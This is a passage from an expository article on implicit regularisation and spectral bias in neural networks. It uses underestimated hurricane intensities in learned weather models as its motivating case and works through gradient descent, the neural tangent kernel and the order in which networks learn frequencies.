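# Implicit regularisation in neural networks and the loss of fine-scale detail

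## What it means for a network to smooth, and what implicit regularisation is

Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from a model's training procedure, without a penalty term in the quantity that training minimises. It matters most for neural networks, which often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples. Many settings of those numbers then fit the examples equally well, so something other than the fit must determine which one training finds. Since about 2018, many papers have argued that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find smooth functions. Some researchers use this tendency to explain why networks often produce images, simulations and weather forecasts with less fine detail than their training data. Others attribute the loss of detail to the error measure, the data or the network's design.

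### A storm that comes out too weak and too wide

In August 2023 Hurricane Dora passed south of the Hawaiian Islands with sustained winds of 115 knots (213 km/h). Pangu-Weather, a neural network that predicts the global weather, forecast that Dora's winds would weaken quickly over the first 24 hours while the ring of strongest wind spread outward. Its forecast for Hurricane Lee a month later showed the same weakening and spreading, though Lee's actual winds held between 100 and 105 knots. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria et al., 2024) shows both cases and evaluates more than 1,200 forecasts by four learned models. Three of the four predicted the storms' positions about as well as the best physics-based systems. At three days, though, the models' wind forecasts were off by about 40 knots on average, and nearly all were too low.

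Other storms show the same widening. Weng and Gori (2025), in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones*, compared storms from 2020 to 2025 and found that Pangu-Weather and another model, Aurora, both overestimate the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, with the largest errors in extreme storms. Newer models still forecast winds that are too weak. For the 2025 season, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, measured an average wind bias of −28.8 knots in AIFS, the learned model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AIFS forecast of Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm, never exceeded tropical-storm strength.

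The training data seem to be part of the reason the core is missing. All four of the 2023 models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which understates the strongest cyclone winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that newer models still produced cyclone intensities close to those in ERA5, even after further training on ECMWF analyses with stronger winds. But DeMaria and colleagues conclude that the data are not the only reason, because the learned models' bias exceeded that of ECMWF's physics-based forecast within 12 hours and kept growing for about three days.

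The network's design may also be at fault, starting with its grid. Allen and colleagues point out that a spacing of 0.25 degrees, roughly 28 km, is too coarse for a cyclone's inner core. But DeMaria and colleagues also tracked storms in a physics-based American forecast with the same grid spacing, and its wind bias stayed roughly constant through the week. A grid of this spacing can evidently represent stronger storms than these networks produce.

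The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, may also cause smoothing. The AIFS forecast of Storm Amy, which hit northwestern Europe in October 2025, had soft fronts and weakened winds. *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) connects these faults with training on squared error, which can reward a blurred forecast when the exact position of a feature is uncertain. None of these diagnoses involves gradient descent itself.

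### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers x, such as the current winds and temperatures at every point of a grid. The network forms weighted sums of these numbers, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and repeats this on the results, layer after layer, to produce an output f(x; w), where w is all the weights. The layout of the sums is the network's architecture.

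Training needs examples, each a pair of an input xᵢ and the correct output yᵢ. The squared-error loss adds up the squared misses:

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here ∇L is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and η is the step size. Large models use variants that estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples, or that rescale the step for each weight, as the Adam optimiser does. L does not measure smoothness, so a function that passes through every example has a loss of zero whether it swings wildly or curves gently between them.

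### Waves, spectra and low-pass filters

Any pattern on a grid is a sum of sine waves, called its Fourier components. A component's wavenumber is the number of its cycles that fit across the grid, and the power spectrum shows how much energy (squared height) the pattern has at each wavenumber. Low wavenumbers are enough to represent a broad ridge of high pressure, but a weather front or the core of a hurricane also requires high ones.

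A low-pass filter keeps long waves and weakens or removes short ones. The simplest way to make one is to average over neighbours, for example by replacing each grid value with half of itself plus a quarter of the value on either side. A wave that repeats every 40 grid points then keeps 99 per cent of its height, a wave that repeats every 4 points keeps half, and a wave that repeats every 2 points vanishes. If the same rule is applied to a toy storm, a single grid point with a wind of 100 and calm air on both sides, the winds become 25, 50, 25. The storm is now both weaker and wider, which is why forecasters who see these two faults together suspect that something in the model is acting as a low-pass filter.

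A smooth output does not prove that, however, because the truth may also be smooth. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) illustrates this with the Poisson equation, which in one dimension gives the shape of a stretched string under a load. The string's response to a load pattern of wavenumber k falls off roughly as 1/k², so ripples half as long produce a quarter of the displacement. A network that had learned this rule perfectly would return outputs much smoother than its inputs without losing any detail in the true solution. The effect that needs explaining is a spectral deficit, in which the output has less energy than the truth at high wavenumbers.

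### One equation in two unknowns

The standard way to make a model prefer simple solutions is to add a penalty to the loss, such as a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector w. Training then fits the examples somewhat less closely but keeps the weights smaller. Implicit regularisation is a preference for simple solutions that arises without such a penalty.

Take a model with two weights and a single training example, which requires that

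w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

Infinitely many pairs (w₁, w₂) satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, among them (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, times the vector (1, 2). The error starts at −5, so the first step leads to (0.5, 1). The error there is −2.5, so the second step leads to (0.75, 1.5). The error halves with every step, and the weights converge to (1, 2). Of all the solutions, (1, 2) is the closest to zero: its length is √5, about 2.24, against 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). The loss has no term for length. Gradient descent reaches the shortest solution because every step is along (1, 2), which keeps the weights on the line through the origin in that direction, and that line contains only one solution.

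The result depends on the starting point as well as the steps. The same procedure started from (0, 5) ends at (−1, 3), the solution nearest to its starting point. From (5, 0) it does not move, since the loss there is already zero.

The argument carries over to any linear model with more unknowns than examples. Each step is a linear combination of the example inputs xᵢ, so the total movement from the start is too. Any other exact solution differs from the one gradient descent reaches by some vector v at right angles to every xᵢ, so by Pythagoras it is farther from the start. Montúfar (2024) states this as a theorem in *Deep Learning*, on the condition that gradient descent drives the loss to zero. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) describes a similar result for logistic regression, which doesn't use squared error. When a plane can separate the two classes, gradient descent turns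 toward the plane with the widest margin, again with no penalty in the loss.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, call the effect regularisation because it acts like a penalty, and implicit because it is a by-product rather than something imposed. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a work in the philosophy of machine learning, reserves "regularisation" for methods that sacrifice some fit, and uses "implicit inductive bias" for a preference that only breaks ties among models that all fit. By that standard, the example above is implicit inductive bias. Most of the technical literature uses "implicit regularisation" for both.

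Neither name implies that the answer is good. If the true weights were (5, 0), gradient descent from zero would still return (1, 2). The preference also depends on how the model is written. Montúfar's slides include a case in which each coefficient is the square of a weight. In the example, this replaces the first equation with u₁ + 2u₂ = 5, where u₁ and u₂ are the squares of the two weights. If the weights start equal and very small, gradient descent on them approaches the solution with the smallest sum of coefficients, (0, 2.5), even though the data, loss and algorithm are unchanged. So what gradient descent prefers always depends on the model and the starting point, which makes it hard to separate training from architecture as possible causes of lost detail.

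Small weights do not by themselves make a function smooth. Suppose that in the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, w₁ multiplies a fast wave and w₂ multiplies a slow wave that the model represents at twice the height. At the solution (1, 2), the fast wave contributes 1 of the required 5 and the slow wave contributes 4. Gradient descent fits most of the total with the slow wave only because that wave is larger in the model. If the heights were reversed, it would favour the fast wave. Whether gradient descent favours smooth functions in a neural network therefore also depends on whether the network represents slow waves at a greater height than fast ones.

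### Two meanings of frequency

Much of the theory concerns a bias toward low frequencies, but "frequency" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them at the outset. One is the input frequency of a network, which the paper calls response frequency: the rate at which the network's output changes as its input changes. The other is the wavenumber of an image or a weather map, which is the rate at which the values change from one grid point to the next.

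Some networks store a single picture, taking the position of a pixel as input and giving its brightness as output. Moving across the picture means changing the input, so if the output changes only slowly with the input, the picture is blurred. Early demonstrations of the bias towards low frequencies often use functions of one or two variables like this, and in those cases the bias should produce blur.

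In a weather model, by contrast, the input is a whole map, with about a million grid points for each variable, and the output is another whole map. Input frequency describes how much the forecast changes when today's weather changes slightly, and wavenumber describes how fine the forecast's spatial pattern is. A network that ignores its input and always returns the same sharp photograph has zero input frequency, but its output is full of high wavenumbers. A network that returns one uniform value over the whole map, but a value that jumps with every tiny change in the input, has very high input frequency and no spatial detail. The rule that copies input to output responds gently and evenly to changes in the input and preserves every fine feature. A theorem about smoothness in the input therefore does not by itself imply anything about blur on the map.

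### Three meanings of stability

Stability causes the same sort of trouble, because three separate literatures use the word.

In optimisation, a minimum is stable if gradient descent with a given step size η does not leave it, which requires a sharpness of at most 2/η. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the two-weight example the sharpness is 5, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η. A step size of 0.1 halves the error. A step size of 0.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so the weights overshoot further each time and move away from the solution however close to it they started. Every solution in the example has the same sharpness, but in a neural network sharpness varies from one minimum to another, so the step size can rule some of them out.

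In forecasting, stability is a property of a rollout, a long run in which the model uses each output as its next input. A rollout is stable if it stays bounded and realistic. In the 2023 evaluation, three forecasts from the first version of FourCastNet, another learned weather model, were extremely unstable. In two of them, a very small spurious vortex appeared east of Typhoon Mawar after about four days. Within a day its winds exceeded 500 knots, and by the sixth day the area of impossible wind stretched over several thousand kilometres.

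In statistics, a method is stable if a small error in the data causes only a small change in the result. The minimum-norm solution is stable in this sense. If a measurement error turns the 5 into 5.5, the weights move only from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.2). Smoothness in the input makes a network stable in the same way after training, since, as Xu and colleagues note, a function with strong high input frequencies can change its output a great deal when one pixel changes slightly. Averaging over neighbours on the map also protects against noise. The filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ cuts the variance of independent noise to three-eighths of its original value, but it also halves the peak of the toy storm.

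These properties do not imply one another. A network can sit in a stable minimum and still blow up in a rollout, because the stability of the minimum concerns the weights during training, not the weather the network later simulates. The link practitioners care about is damping. A model that shrinks every wave a little at each step cannot blow up, but it loses fine detail. Ten passes of the neighbour filter, for example, reduce a wave that repeats every 4 points to a thousandth of its height. Too little control over the small scales can make a simulation fail. Ainslie and colleagues point to turbulence simulations in which small scales that the network did not learn in training grow during the run and ruin it.

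### The account as a chain of premises

Papers often claim in a single clause that training itself removes fine detail. In a typical example, *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026), which studies networks that restore degraded images, states that networks prefer low-frequency functions, "which yields smoother reconstructions in practice". The claim depends on four premises.

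1. Gradient training favours functions that vary slowly with their input.
2. The trained model still has this preference when training ends.
3. Smoothness in the input shows up as blur in the output.
4. No other cause is enough to produce the blur.

The evidence for the premise about gradient training is mostly about how fast networks learn different kinds of variation. Networks tend to fit slow variation before fast variation. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) named this tendency spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, and Xu and colleagues call it the frequency principle.

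A network that fits slow waves early and fast waves late still fits both if training runs long enough, so learning speed alone does not determine the trained model. In the two-weight example, the error goes to zero, and gradient descent has a lasting effect only on what the data leave undetermined. A preference for slow waves can therefore outlast training in two ways: training stops before the network has fit the fast waves, or the examples do not determine them. The second is quite possible for a forecast model, which has a million grid points per map and a limited record of past weather to learn from.

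If a network maps positions to pixel values and varies smoothly with its input, the image it produces is also smooth. For networks that map one field to another, this conclusion needs a further argument, as the example of the sharp-edged photograph shows.

Of the four claims, the claim that no other cause is enough is the easiest to challenge. ERA5 understates peak winds, the grid is coarse, and squared error can favour a weakened core. If any of these would have blurred Dora without any contribution from gradient descent, the blur is not evidence of implicit regularisation. The weaker claim that training adds to blur from other sources could still be true. Distinguishing the two claims would require changing only the training procedure while keeping the data, grid and loss the same. If the core still faded, another cause would be enough to explain its loss.

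## Why gradient descent learns slow variation before fast variation

### The experiments of 2018

In the summer of 2018 two groups independently reported that networks fit slow variation before fast variation. Rahaman and colleagues added together ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, and sampled the sum at 200 evenly spaced points. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units to predict the curve's height at a given position. Its activation (the fixed nonlinear function that follows each weighted sum) was the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured how much of each wave the output contained over 80,000 training steps. On average over ten runs with randomly shifted waves, the slower waves appeared first. The order stayed the same when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, and so contributed a hundred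 times as much to the squared error.

Rahaman and colleagues also took trained networks, changed all the weights slightly in random directions, and measured the waves again. The fast waves lost height much sooner than the slow ones. They infer that only a small region of weight space produces fast waves, because many weights must have exactly the right values together.

In parallel work, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018) describes training a network on sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 to make a staircase and sampled at 600 points. Here too the slowest wave had the smallest amplitude, but the network still fitted the waves in order of frequency, lowest first. The order was the same in networks with one hidden layer and with tens of them, with ReLU and the smooth S-shaped function tanh, and with plain gradient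 descent and Adam.

Images are harder to test because a classifier's input has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to compute a Fourier transform. The following year, Xu and colleagues used a cruder method that split the labels into two parts. For each training image, they averaged the labels of all the images, giving more weight to similar images, and treated the result as the slowly varying part. The remainder was the fast part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and tracked the error in each part. The slow part converged much faster on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). One of the networks was VGG16, a large image classifier of the time. A two-way split can't show that a network learns every frequency in order, but it does show that the effect extends beyond one-dimensional curves.

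### How errors shrink during training

The explanation starts from a single step of gradient descent. Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ be the network's error on example i. The gradient of the squared-error loss is Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ), where ∇f(xⱼ) lists how much the output at xⱼ changes per unit change in each weight. A step therefore changes the weights by −η Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ). If the step is small, the output at xᵢ changes by the dot product of this vector with ∇f(xᵢ):

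change in f(xᵢ) = −η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ,  where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how far a correction on example j also moves the output on example i. Since yᵢ is constant, the error changes by the same amount as the output, and after s steps

r(s+1) = (I − ηK) r(s)

where I is the identity matrix. In the two-weight example there was one training example with gradient (1, 2), so K was the single number 1² + 2² = 5, which is why a step size of 0.1 halved the error.

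In a real network, K changes as the weights change. The usual simplification replaces the network with its linear approximation in the weights, taken at their starting values, which makes K constant. This approximation is nearly exact for very wide networks, because tiny changes in a great many weights add up to the required change in the output. This limit is called the kernel regime.

A case with two training examples shows how K determines which parts of the error shrink first. Suppose the two inputs lie close together, so that K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it. The targets are 3 and 1, the network starts at 0 on both, and the step size is 0.5. After one step the outputs are 1.9 and 1.7. Their average is 1.8, close to the correct value of 2, but the gap between them is 0.2 and should be 2. After ten steps the average is correct to two decimals, but the gap is 1.30 and doesn't reach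 1.99 until step fifty.

This happens because correcting the output at one input changes the output at the other almost as much. The corrections therefore add up when the two errors have the same sign and nearly cancel when the signs differ. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the eigenvectors of K, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so each step multiplies the shared error by 1 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.1 and the difference between the errors by 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

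With n examples, K has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any error is a sum of them. A step multiplies the component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. After s small steps the component has shrunk by a factor of about exp(−λt), where t = ηs is the training time. If the network's output starts at zero, training has by then built up the fraction

g(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

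of that component of the target. So at any moment the network's output on the training points is the target with each component multiplied by its own g. That is a filter, and it is a low-pass filter if the slow components have the large eigenvalues.

A larger step size does not get round this, because η must stay below the same limit as for a stable minimum, 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of K. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that a component with eigenvalue λ then needs on the order of λmax/λ steps. The number of steps therefore depends on the spread of the eigenvalues, since a larger step size can compensate when they are all small.

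### A filter whose cut-off moves with time

Suppose the eigenvectors are sine waves and the wave with k cycles has eigenvalue 1/k². By time t, the network has then learned a fraction 1 − exp(−t/k²) of that wave.

| Cycles k | Fraction learned at t = 10 | Fraction learned at t = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

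The values for k = 1, 3 and 10 at t = 10 reappear at t = 1000 for k = 10, 30 and 100, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long to learn. At time t, the wave that is half learned has about 1.2√t cycles, which is 3.8 at t = 10 and 38 at t = 1000. Doubling the training time raises this cut-off by only 41 per cent.

The cut-off is also gradual. A wave that is 10 per cent learned has 4.7 times the frequency of one that is 90 per cent learned. When training stops, the network therefore reproduces a wide band of frequencies too weakly, with no sharp limit of resolution.

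These numbers matter most for a network that stores a picture as a function of position. A row of 1,000 pixels can hold a wave of at most 500 cycles, which under this rule takes 250,000 times as long to learn as a wave of one cycle.

### Why slow waves have the larger eigenvalues

Whether the eigenvectors are sine waves depends on the network and the data. They are in the simplest case, where the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Every row of K is then a shifted copy of the same list of numbers, so multiplying by K replaces each value with a weighted sum over its neighbours, much like the filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼. Applied to a sine wave, this sum changes the height but not the frequency, and the eigenvalue is the ratio of the new height to the old. A kernel that is large for nearby inputs and falls off smoothly with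 distance preserves slow waves and cancels fast ones, so slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and the network learns them quickly.

In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), Basri, Jacobs and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. For inputs on the circle, they are about 0.226 for one cycle, 0.056 for two, 0.011 for three and 0.001 for ten. For a large number of cycles k, they approach 1/(π²k²), so the 1/k² decay in the worked example also applies to a network that people train. The order of learning does not strictly follow frequency, because the eigenvalue for a constant, 0.176, is lower than the one for a single cycle.

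The power of 2 comes from the slope of the ReLU, which is a step from 0 to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to a weight inside the network contains this slope. A step contains waves of every frequency, with heights that fall as 1/k. Each entry of K multiplies two such gradients together, which squares the heights and gives 1/k².

The decay is steeper on the surface of a ball, where each frequency k has 2k + 1 separate patterns instead of the two (sine and cosine) on a circle. The same energy is spread over more patterns, so each gets about 1/k³. Basri and colleagues found numerically that the exponent keeps rising by roughly one for each extra dimension. High-dimensional inputs should therefore make fast variation of a given frequency even slower to learn.

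An activation such as tanh has no jump in its value or any derivative. The amplitudes of its frequency components fall exponentially with frequency, at a rate that depends on how steep the unit is, and the eigenvalues also fall exponentially, or nearly so. High frequencies therefore take much longer to learn than with the ReLU. If the eigenvalue were exp(−k), training for a hundred times as long would add only 4.6 to the cut-off frequency, whereas with the ReLU it multiplies the cut-off by ten.

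Xu and colleagues also attribute the low-frequency preference to the smoothness of common activations. Rahaman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ReLU networks by proving that the Fourier transform of any such network falls off as a power of frequency, and that the size of the weights limits the size of the fast components. Weights grow only gradually in training, so the network can only learn fast components late. In their sine-wave experiment, the weight matrices grew as the network fitted the faster waves.

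In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct correlation functions, which describe how quantities at different points of a physical system vary together. They gave the network a symmetry, the function's behaviour at one end and its value at a single point, and in their examples it recovered the known function to within a few percent. They attribute this accuracy to the networks' bias towards smooth functions. Networks with tanh or a similar smooth activation worked, while ReLU networks gave rougher, less accurate results.

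### Testing the predicted speeds

Basri and colleagues tested the k² law by training networks on waves of a single frequency k around a circle, sampled at 1,001 points. They counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5 per cent of its starting value. This number grew as k to the power 1.94 for a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units. The power was the same for a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a ten-layer residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. On the surface of a ball, the powers lay between 2.74 and 3.13, close to the predicted value of about 3.

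They also show a network that learned the sum of two waves with 4 and 14 cycles. It fitted the slower wave after 50 passes and the whole function after about 22,000. The k² law predicts a ratio of about 12 between these times for equal accuracy, not 440, so this example illustrates the order of learning but isn't good evidence for the rate, for which the timing runs are good evidence.

The agreement is closer than the theory at the time could justify. The theorem that Basri and colleagues relied on needs a width that grows as the seventh power of the number of examples, which for 1,001 points is about 10²¹ units. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks in the Kernel Regime*, by Bowman and Montúfar, closed much of this gap with a theorem that allows the width to be of the same order as the number of examples and the layers to be convolutional or residual. The theorem also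 covers the error over all possible inputs, whereas earlier versions mostly dealt with the training points.

For a network of a given width, the theorem covers only a limited training time, because the width it requires grows as the fourth power of that time. Doubling the time requires sixteen times the width. The approximation is also most accurate for components with large eigenvalues. The theorem describes the beginning of training, when the filter is strongest. It also excludes the ReLU, because it requires an activation with a continuous slope.

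It is less clear what happens when the kernel changes. Kalvankar's master's thesis, *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), studied a ReLU network on the circle. With the kernel held at its starting value, limited data and limited width caused only mild errors, which shrank as one over the square root of the number of samples or units. When the kernel of a narrow network could change, the network reached a lower loss by strengthening the kernel's lowest-frequency components. Leaving the kernel regime therefore strengthened the bias towards low frequencies in this setting. Kalvankar has no theory for this, and one small network on a circle is weak evidence about networks in general.

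### Stopping early as a penalty

The filter g(t) acts much like a penalty added to the loss. *Gradient Descent as a Shrinkage Operator for Spectral Bias* (Lucey, 2025) makes this comparison for a network with one input and one hidden layer in which only the output weights change. The output is linear in those weights, so the error equation is exact. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty of p/2 times the squared length of the weights keeps a fraction λ/(λ + p) of each component, while gradient descent keeps 1 − exp(−λt). These fractions are close when p = 1/t, so stopping after time t is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty of strength 1/t. The penalty and gradient descent keep 0.09 and 0.10 at λt = 0.1, 0.50 and 0.63 at λt = 1, and 0.91 and 1.00 at λt = 10.

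Lucey turns this into a rule for choosing how long to train. With a step size of 1/λmax, it takes about λmax/λ steps to fit the component with eigenvalue λ. Lucey tested the rule by fitting one row of 256 pixels from a standard test photograph of peppers with 1,024 hidden units. When Lucey set the number of steps to fit a chosen number of components, networks with tanh and ReLU activations reconstructed the row about as well as a direct sum of that many sine waves, so the number of steps controlled how blurred the result was.

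The same control had no effect on networks with bump-shaped activations, such as the Gaussian or the sinc function, which has a central peak with ripples on either side. Their eigenvalues stay nearly level up to a certain frequency and then drop steeply, so gradient descent learns all the waves below that frequency at about the same speed. The width of the bump, an architectural choice, sets the blur in these networks.

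The more usual activations show a similar gradation. Lucey compared a step, a ReLU and a squared ReLU, in order of increasing smoothness, and the eigenvalues fell faster the smoother the activation. The squared ReLU needed so many training steps that Lucey considers it unusable with gradient descent. So the same training procedure can give a strong low-pass filter, a weak one or almost none, depending on the activation.

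### When slow variation does not come first

The order in which gradient descent learns frequencies comes entirely from the matrix in the error equation, and a different matrix can reverse it. Xu and colleagues show this with the Poisson equation, which they solved both with a network and with the Jacobi method, an old technique that repeatedly adjusts each grid value to agree with its neighbours. The network found the slow parts of the solution first, and the Jacobi method found the fast parts first. They then trained the network briefly and passed its answer to the Jacobi method to finish. Switching too early left slow errors that the Jacobi method could hardly remove, and switching too late wasted time because the network was inefficient at reducing the fast ones.

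Even in neural networks, a small design choice can break this order. Most networks add an adjustable constant, the bias term, to each weighted sum. Basri and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no bias terms has an eigenvalue of exactly zero for 3, 5, 7 and every higher odd number of cycles around the circle. It cannot learn a wave with three cycles, however long it trains, though it easily learns one with four. When they fitted such a network to 51 points on a three-cycle wave, adjusting only its output weights, the curve combined even frequencies to pass through every point but bore no resemblance to the wave between them.

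The bias toward slow variation also depends on the shape of the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on a closed curve in the plane, a circle bent into a flower with up to 20 petals, and trained the network to fit waves of 20 to 200 cycles along it. With more petals, the bias was weaker and the waves were easier to fit. A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a strongly bent curve, so a wave that is fast along the data may be slow in the input space.

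Combette and colleagues conclude more generally that the order of learning follows the data's principal modes, the patterns across examples that account for most of the variation in the inputs. For example, in a linear model f = w · x, the gradient of f with respect to the weights is the input, so Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ, and the eigenvectors of K are the principal modes of the data. If the inputs vary a lot in some direction, the network quickly learns whatever depends on that direction.

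The new part of their result concerns deep nonlinear networks in the limit of infinite width followed by infinite depth. The starting weights are at a critical point where signals pass through many layers without losing the differences between inputs. K then becomes proportional to the matrix of correlations between the network's responses to each pair of inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the correlation matrix of the inputs themselves, so the modes of the data again determine the order of learning.

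Their example is a network that first converts a position into a long list of sine waves with randomly drawn frequencies, a common trick for fitting fine detail. If the frequencies scatter around zero, the eigenvalues are largest at low frequency and the familiar order follows. If they scatter around some other value μ with spread σ, the eigenvalue of a wave of frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²)

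which peaks at ω = μ. With μ = 10 and σ = 2, for instance, a wave of frequency 10 trains about 130,000 times as fast as a constant. The network learns fast variation first and would take an enormously long time to get the average right.

The reversal is a calculation in the kernel regime, but Combette and colleagues checked numerically that K matches the correlation matrix, for networks of 256 units per layer and up to 256 layers. The match was nearly perfect when the starting weight matrices were orthogonal (so that they preserve lengths and angles, up to a scale). With ordinary random weights, fluctuations grow with depth and spoil the match. Results from simpler models still support the claim that data modes set the order. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) reports that linear versions of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also learn the modes with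 the most variance in the training data first. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* reports that linear models that map one field to another learn all modes at the same rate when the inputs contain equal variance at every wavenumber.

This changes what the 2018 experiments can prove. The kernel explanation implies a preference for low frequencies only when the kernel depends solely on the distance between inputs and the inputs are evenly distributed (*Spectral methods*, 2026). In other cases, we can still reliably say that gradient descent learns the components with large eigenvalues first. These components often vary slowly because common activations are smooth and much natural data varies mostly at large scales, but neither reason is a property of gradient descent.

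### When learning speed shapes the trained network

For any positive eigenvalue λ, 1 − exp(−λt) approaches 1 as t grows, so gradient descent eventually fits every component of the training data whose eigenvalue is positive. The network from Basri and colleagues that had learned only the four-cycle wave after 50 passes eventually learned both waves. Slow learning leaves a trained network too smooth only when something cuts the later stages of training short.

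The simplest cause of lost detail is that training ends too soon. For a ReLU network on a circle, the cut-off frequency rises only as the square root of the training time, so training a little longer adds little detail. The loss may level off well before the network learns the fast components, and the total remaining error can be small because these components usually have little energy.

Noise in the training data is a reason to stop training early. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart, after adding to the target values a wave that varied with the brightness of the image. A slow wave lowered the network's best score on new images, and higher waves lowered it more. A fast wave hardly affected the best score, because the network learned the digits before it learned the wave. In a related test, with fast noise of a different form, the output matched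 the clean target at about the 200th step, then drifted away as the network fitted the noise.

Basri and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on MNIST when half of the training labels were random. Accuracy on clean test images first rose sharply, then declined as the network memorised the wrong labels.

Early stopping also removes real detail. Suppose a wave with ten cycles has a true height of 0.1, and noise in the training data adds a typical error of 0.3 to that height. If the network fits the wave completely, its expected squared error on this component is 0.3² = 0.09. If it learns none of the wave, the error is 0.1² = 0.01. With eigenvalues of 1/k², stopping at t = 10 leaves the wave at about a tenth of its height and gives an error of 0.009, almost the lowest possible, so nearly erasing a real feature lowers the error. Choosing the stopping time by held-out error therefore loses real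 detail in exchange for lower error at every frequency where noise exceeds signal, and the learned function is smoother than the truth.

Eigenvalues close to zero have the same effect as stopping training early. Bowman and Montúfar computed K for LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on 2,000 handwritten digits, and found a handful of large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones. Components far enough down such a tail take too long to train in practice. With smooth activations, the eigenvalues fall so steeply that this can happen at quite low frequencies. If they fell as exp(−k), a wave with 30 cycles would take about 4 trillion times as long to learn as a wave with one. Real tanh networks can learn high frequencies faster than this when their weights grow, because larger weights make the units steeper, but K then changes during training and the simple filter no longer applies.

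In all these cases the result is smooth only if the network also started smooth. The filter acts on the error, which is the gap between the target and the starting function, so a component that training has not reached stays as it was at the start. Those components are missing from the output if it started near zero, but a network that starts with large random weights already has a lot of fast variation, which remains until training removes it.

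Xu and colleagues tested this in 2018 by fitting a staircase at 600 points twice, with starting weights of typical size 0.1 and then 10. Both networks fitted the training points well, but on 1,200 test points the network with small starting weights followed the staircase while the other oscillated strongly. They report that with large starting weights it was hard to see the network learn slow variation before fast variation. The extra oscillation came from the starting function and remained because the training points did not constrain the curve enough to remove it.

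## Which smooth function a very wide network ends up with

Once training has fitted every example exactly, the order in which the network learned slow and fast variation no longer matters at the training points. Between those points, the data allow any curve. Suppose a network with one input has five examples, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with targets 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which form a sharp bump with only one sample on it. Straight lines from point to point fit these data exactly, as do a rounded curve and a curve that rises to 50 between every pair of neighbouring samples. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out which curve gradient descent reaches when the network has a single, very wide hidden layer of ReLUs.

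### Many small bends cost less than one large bend

Each hidden unit in such a network computes the ReLU of wx + b, which is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other, so the unit has a kink at that point. The network's output is the sum of the units, each multiplied by its output weight v, and its slope changes by v|w| at each kink. The output is therefore made of straight segments, but with thousands of units it can look like a smooth curve.

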